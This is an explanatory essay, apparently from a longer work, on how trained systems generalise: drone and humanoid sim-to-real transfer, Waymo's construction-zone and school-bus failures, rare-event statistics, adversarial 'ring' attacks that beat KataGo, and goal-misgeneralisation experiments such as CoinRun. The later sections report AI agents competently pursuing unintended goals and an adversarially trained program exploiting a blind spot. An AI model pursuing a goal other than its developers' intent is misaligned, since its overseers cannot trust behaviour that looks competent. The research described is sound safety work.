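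Adding other drones can be a harder change for a policy than moving it to new hardware. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulated races with up to four drones. In real-world time trials, their policy's best time for three laps was 16.07 seconds, against 17.11 for a five-time Swiss champion, though it used an external motion-capture system. Policies trained to fly alone were just as quick in simulation, but four copies racing together had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate because they all took the same line.

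### Humanoids

*FADA* (2026) says that domain randomisation is now standard for humanoid robots, but that broad randomisation often makes them overly conservative. One large example is System 0, the part of Helix 02 that keeps Figure's robot balanced. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says that this 10-million-weight network learned to follow more than 1,000 hours of human motion. It trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with domain randomisation, and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. In Figure's demonstration, the robot walked around a kitchen for four minutes, unloading and reloading a dishwasher, but one successful run isn't enough to estimate how often it falls.

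The number of environments is also a poor guide to how far the policy will generalise. If friction never went below 0.3 in any of them, even 200,000 environments would include no ice. Figure does not give its ranges. *X-WBC* (2026), which describes a controller for several humanoids, varies static friction from 0.3 to 1.6 and shifts the robot's centre of mass by up to 10 cm in training. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), on humanoids with extra limbs, varies body mass by only 10 per cent. A narrow range is reasonable for body mass, which a developer can measure, but would be riskier for friction, since the developer may not know what floors a customer has.

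### Range, feedback or built-in physics?

One explanation for this success is that real conditions fell within the range randomised in training. The drone results of Ferede and colleagues support this, since 10 per cent randomisation turned failure into success. But the Laikago walked on real ground after training without randomised physics, and Xie and colleagues conclude that randomisation is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings.

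Feedback probably explains the Laikago's success. Suppose a robot starts drifting sideways at 5 cm a second, and 100 times a second its policy measures the remaining drift and commands a correction that should remove a quarter of it. If the motors are 20 per cent weaker than in the simulator, each correction removes only a fifth, and the robot ends up 2.5 mm off course instead of 2 mm. A thrown ball gets no such corrections, so launching it 20 per cent too slowly makes it land 36 per cent short.

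When Xie and colleagues removed the policy's measurement of body velocity, the real robot often fell sideways. Neither randomisation nor training with sideways pushes made up for this. Transfer also failed with stiffer motor control, because the legs followed their planned positions too rigidly when a foot touched the ground earlier or later than expected.

Feedback was not enough for the racing drones, though. Ferede and colleagues' network trained without randomisation received measurements 1,000 times a second and still missed most of the gates. This is probably because a racing drone flies near the limit of its motors, whereas a trotting robot usually has strength to spare. If a turn already needs full thrust in the simulator and the real motors are weaker, the drone has no extra thrust for corrections.

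The third explanation is that the simulator already contains the physics. Its programmers wrote in Newton's laws, so the policy only has to learn how to act under them. This is a large advantage over a video model, which has to learn from pictures how things fall. Randomisation changes the constants in the equations but not their form. A policy therefore gets no practice with effects the equations leave out. Swift needed real flight data to correct for such effects, and Geles and colleagues had to add a model of the air that drones push down onto one another.

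All three explanations seem to be partly right. The simulator supplies the right kind of problem, randomisation covers uncertainty about its constants, and feedback deals with moderate errors that remain. Tests outside the training range give some idea of how much feedback can add:

| Change | Training range | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the A1 | 0 to 6 kg | 12 kg, real robot | High success rate |
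| Delay on the Laikago | 0 to 20 ms | Up to 32 ms, simulated and real | Stayed balanced |
| Drones in a race | Up to 4 | 8, simulated | Completed 56% of the race on average, down from about 90% with 4 |
| Controller for the larger drone on the smaller one | ±30% around the larger drone's constants | Smaller drone, simulated | Crashed in every run |

With adaptation, the A1 could carry twice its maximum training load. Without adaptation, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward with loads above 8 kg. The drones failed much more abruptly. The smaller drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger one, so it may be unable to perform manoeuvres that suit the larger one. A single network trained on a range that included both drones crashed in only 5.4 per cent of simulated runs on the smaller drone and 1.2 per cent on the larger one.

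Some apparent extrapolation is less impressive when examined closely. The Abu Dhabi drone stayed stable on its fastest lap even though the measured forces at times differed from the standard model by more than 30 per cent. But its training had varied most of the constants by 45 per cent, so those forces may have been within the range it had practised. In simulated tests, Kumar and colleagues raised the maximum friction from 4.5 to 6, which makes almost no difference because a foot already hardly slips at 4.5.

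### Why hands are harder than feet

A walking robot has many chances to correct itself. If one foot slips, the next step can restore its balance. A robot hand that drops a glass cannot try again, and each new object has a different weight, shape and surface.

Contact is also difficult to simulate. Lee and colleagues noted in 2020 that simulators were severely limited in modelling soft contact, slipping and crumbling ground. ANYmal coped because it needed only to stay upright and keep moving. Its feet could usually land a few centimetres off without causing trouble, but a robot hand with the same error would miss a pill.

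Simulation can still be enough for simple handling, such as carrying a rigid box between two arms, which can succeed despite sizeable errors. *AdaptManip* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that learned to lift and carry boxes in simulation, then did so in reality without further tuning. Training varied the box's weight, size, friction and centre of mass, as well as the robot's own physics.

Caution may not help with more delicate objects. To hold a 300-gram paper cup of water between two fingers, each finger must press with at least mg/2μ, which is 1.8 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.8 and 7.4 newtons if it is 0.2. If the cup crumples at 5 newtons, no single grip force works across that range, so the robot has to sense how slippery the cup is while holding it. A walking robot, by contrast, can usually slow down. The company Figure describes simulation training only for Helix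 02's balance. For picking up pills and pressing a syringe, the robot also relies on cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as the weight of three grams.

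## What happens when a capable system meets a rare event?

A walking robot that slips on unfamiliar ground can often recover with its next step. A driverless car at high speed has less room for error, and it meets more kinds of situation than any developer can list. Some, such as a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic by hand, are edge cases, meaning they are rare and the training data included few or no examples of them. A car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still handle some edge cases badly.

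### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. An analysis by Waymo compares them with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes that injured someone, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. By the same analysis, the cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

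The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a similar result for about 50 million earlier miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of any kind that a driver would normally report to the police.

These figures describe the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo left freeways out of its comparison because its cars had driven too few miles on them, and none of its five cities gets much snow. The cars also use only roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The record is therefore strong evidence about familiar city streets and weaker evidence about anything else. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out traffic violations that don't cause one.

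### Closed lanes and deep water

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a freeway lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo told the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

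The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars but still had no final fix at the end of the month. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

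A system may recognise a hazard and still fail to respond safely. In April 2026, a Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

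Withdrawing from freeways was the same kind of response. When a developer can't quickly teach a system to handle a new setting, the developer can restrict it to settings like those it already handles. This works only if someone can predict where the rare event is likely. Weather forecasts give some warning of floods, but there is no similar warning that a police officer will step into a junction.

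### Cars that stopped for school buses, then drove on

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software already included features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release some cars wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way, so they moved on.

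No collisions resulted, so a count of crashes would have missed the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation after a single incident. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then and were driving about two million more each week, so NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had occurred. Topka, who runs the regulator's defects office, later cited 19 documented violations in Austin.

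Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but violations continued, in at least one case for a different reason. On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and says five other vehicles also passed the bus.

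*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the update had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

Human drivers also pass school buses, but their mistakes are less correlated. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a situation that one car mishandles is likely to cause errors in others, as it did with the seven cars in one night. Shared software also makes repairs faster, since a good update can correct the whole fleet within days.

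### What a clean record can show

Suppose, for illustration, that an event happens once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 830 years, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet it about every five weeks. Waymo argues that its cars must be handling many difficult situations well, because at this scale they meet such situations regularly and still have a low crash rate. This argument is good for situations that come up every week, but it gives little evidence about those that come up once in several years.

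If an event has never happened, its rate may still be above zero. Write p for the chance of the event in any one mile. If miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

If the rate were any higher, the event would probably have happened already. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in three of its cities, so the rule applies directly. The upper bounds below are calculated from Waymo's mileage.

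| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound, serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence that the cars are safer there than human drivers. The Atlanta record alone is not enough to show this, because human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare them statistically. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles (an invented round figure), a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show that its rate was no higher.

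The rule also assumes that p stays the same. A new software release can change p, as the school-bus failures show, so a long record with old software is weak evidence about the new release. According to the recall notice, the behaviour appeared only with the August 2025 release. By then the cars had driven more than 100 million miles without it, which would have given an upper bound of 0.03 per million miles. Between 25 September and 14 November they received 12 citations for it. At two million miles a week, that is about 0.84 per million miles, or 28 times the bound.

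Miles driven are not always independent either because, like Figure's robot trials within one home, many of them can test the same conditions. If a thousand cars safely pass the same set of cones, this shows only that they can handle those cones.

### Estimating what has not happened yet

The 3/n rule needs someone to name the event first. A different method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, estimates how often events of an unseen kind will occur:

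chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁/N

N is the number of events so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. This works because an event removed at random from the log would have surprised someone who knew only the rest of the log if no other event was of the same kind. The chance of that is N₁/N, since N₁ of the N events are the only ones of their kind.

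Suppose a hypothetical fleet records 2,000 unusual events in 10 million miles, and 120 kinds of event, such as a sofa falling off a lorry, appear only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is 120/2,000, or 6 per cent. Over the next million miles, the fleet would have about 200 unusual events, and around 12 would be of kinds it had not recorded before.

The estimated chance of meeting something new depends on how finely the developer sorts events. If every arrangement of cones counts as its own kind, almost everything is new, but if all road works count as one kind, the log may look complete while the cars still fail at particular closures. The estimate also applies only to more driving of the same sort, so a log from city streets can't be used to estimate the chance on freeways. Nor does a 6 per cent chance of something new measure how dangerous it will be.

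### Looking for rare cases in simulation

Developers can test a system on rare events by replaying recorded drives with changes, such as a pedestrian who steps out a second later, or by reconstructing accidents from reports. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver.

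Testers can also make rare events common in a simulator and correct for the added frequency afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a child runs out from behind a parked van in one drive in a million. A tester puts the child in 1,000 of 10,000 simulated drives, and the car hits the child in 20 of them, or 2 per cent. The rate of such collisions on real roads would then be 2 per cent of one in a million, or two per 100 million drives. Simulating ordinary traffic would take 50 million drives on average to produce one such collision.

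This calculation requires someone to think of the scene and estimate how often it really occurs. A world model trained on recordings of real driving can make it easier to create a wide variety of scenes. In February 2026 Waymo described such a model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces matching data for the car's cameras and laser scanners, and can simulate a tornado or an elephant on the road.

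But a world model also learns from a finite sample, and a rare event may be as scarce in its training data as in the car's. Current video models make falling objects accelerate too slowly, so a generated sofa might take too long to fall off a lorry, and a car trained on it might react too late. This matters less for closed lanes, because the car mainly has to recognise the cones. A useful check is to simulate real events, such as the May construction-zone failures, and see whether the simulated cars make the same mistakes.

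Another approach is to train a second program to find situations where the first one fails. The best-known results come from the board game Go.

### How superhuman Go programs lost to a ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players.

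In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. A later version won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It relied on a specific tactic rather than generally strong play. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of its own, then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually failed to defend until it was too late, although a competent amateur would have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based program, with no computer help during play.

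KataGo had evidently learned something about when a group is in danger, or it would lose to ordinary opponents. One suggestion is that its network counts a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This could give the right total for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the information could travel all the way round, and the network could count some liberties twice. A ring with four liberties would then look as safe as a group with eight. On this account, KataGo had learned an imperfect procedure rather than the true rule or a set of memorised positions. The procedure works for almost every group that arises when KataGo plays itself, because large surrounded rings are rare in those games.

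Random testing would be a poor way to find this fault. If a dangerous ring came up once in 10,000 ordinary games, KataGo's results would barely suffer. But an opponent who knows about the ring can produce it in nearly every game, so its rarity in ordinary play no longer protects KataGo. Similarly, driverless cars meet road works by chance, but someone who wanted to stop the cars might deliberately look for their weaknesses.

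Tom Tseng, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. One added hand-made ring positions to KataGo's training. Another alternated between training new attackers and training the program against them. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points without passing information from neighbour to neighbour. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 78 to 91 per cent of games. Most of their successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

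The transformer's failure suggests that passing information between neighbours is not the whole explanation. The rarity of rings in self-play may matter more. Training on known rings protected better against those rings than against new ones. Similarly, adding one school bus in strange poses to an image classifier's training data did little to help it recognise other school buses.

### Keeping the skill, pursuing the wrong thing

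KataGo was still playing to win when it lost its ring of stones, but it misjudged the position. A system can also fail when its skills still work, if it uses them for something its developer did not intend.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past pits, walls and enemies to reach a coin. The researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for getting the coin. The levels were randomly generated, but in training the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped the pits and dodged the enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

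Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The training was underspecified because "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour either goal. The position of the coin was a spurious cue, like a familiar background in a photograph. The experiment also distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from losing skill. An agent that had lost its skill would have fallen into pits, but this one reached the end of the level competently and would have scored well on a test that measured only how well it avoided obstacles.

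The distinction matters for safety measures. A car that is uncertain about a school bus can stop and ask for help, as the one in Austin did, but a system that competently pursues the wrong aim may show no uncertainty. The earlier school-bus failures looked like competent pursuit of a wrong aim from outside, since the cars drove on smoothly to avoid being in the way. But Waymo had deliberately programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses, and the software prioritised that aim at the wrong time, whereas nobody had intended CoinRun's agent to seek the end of the level for its own sake.

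Another of the 2022 experiments makes it less likely that the agent had no goal and had merely learned to keep moving right. The researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still found its way to the corner through mazes it had never seen, which takes more than a fixed habit of movement. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues looked inside a similar maze network and found that it pursued several goals, depending on the situation. They identified 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese, so the network had learned where the cheese was, though it did not always head for it. They could partly control where the agent went by changing these channels.

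### Later examples and a possible remedy

In 2022, Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind collected several other cases of goal misgeneralisation. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

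Another case involved the language model Gopher. Its prompt contained examples in which it output questions about the values of unknown quantities before working out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher could do the arithmetic, but it sometimes followed the pattern in the examples and first output a pointless question, such as what the value of 6 was.

The simplest remedy is to train on situations where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it. But if such levels are very rare, ordinary training only weakly penalises ignoring the coin. If one level in 1,000 has a moved coin and a coin is worth 1 point, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.001 points per level on average, a difference that noise in training can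 easily hide.

In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied training on regret instead, which is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets:

regret = best possible reward − reward obtained

An agent that runs past a moved coin has a regret of 1 on that level, however rare the level is. A training program that selects levels with high regret will keep selecting levels with moved coins until the agent collects them. The researchers proved that an agent can pursue the wrong goal while earning nearly the highest possible average reward, but not while nearly minimising its worst regret. In small grid worlds, practical versions of this method were more robust than ordinary randomised training, though they did not always find the right policy.

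The method can choose only from levels the generator can produce. If all of these levels have the coin at the far right, an agent that runs to the end has no regret on any of them.
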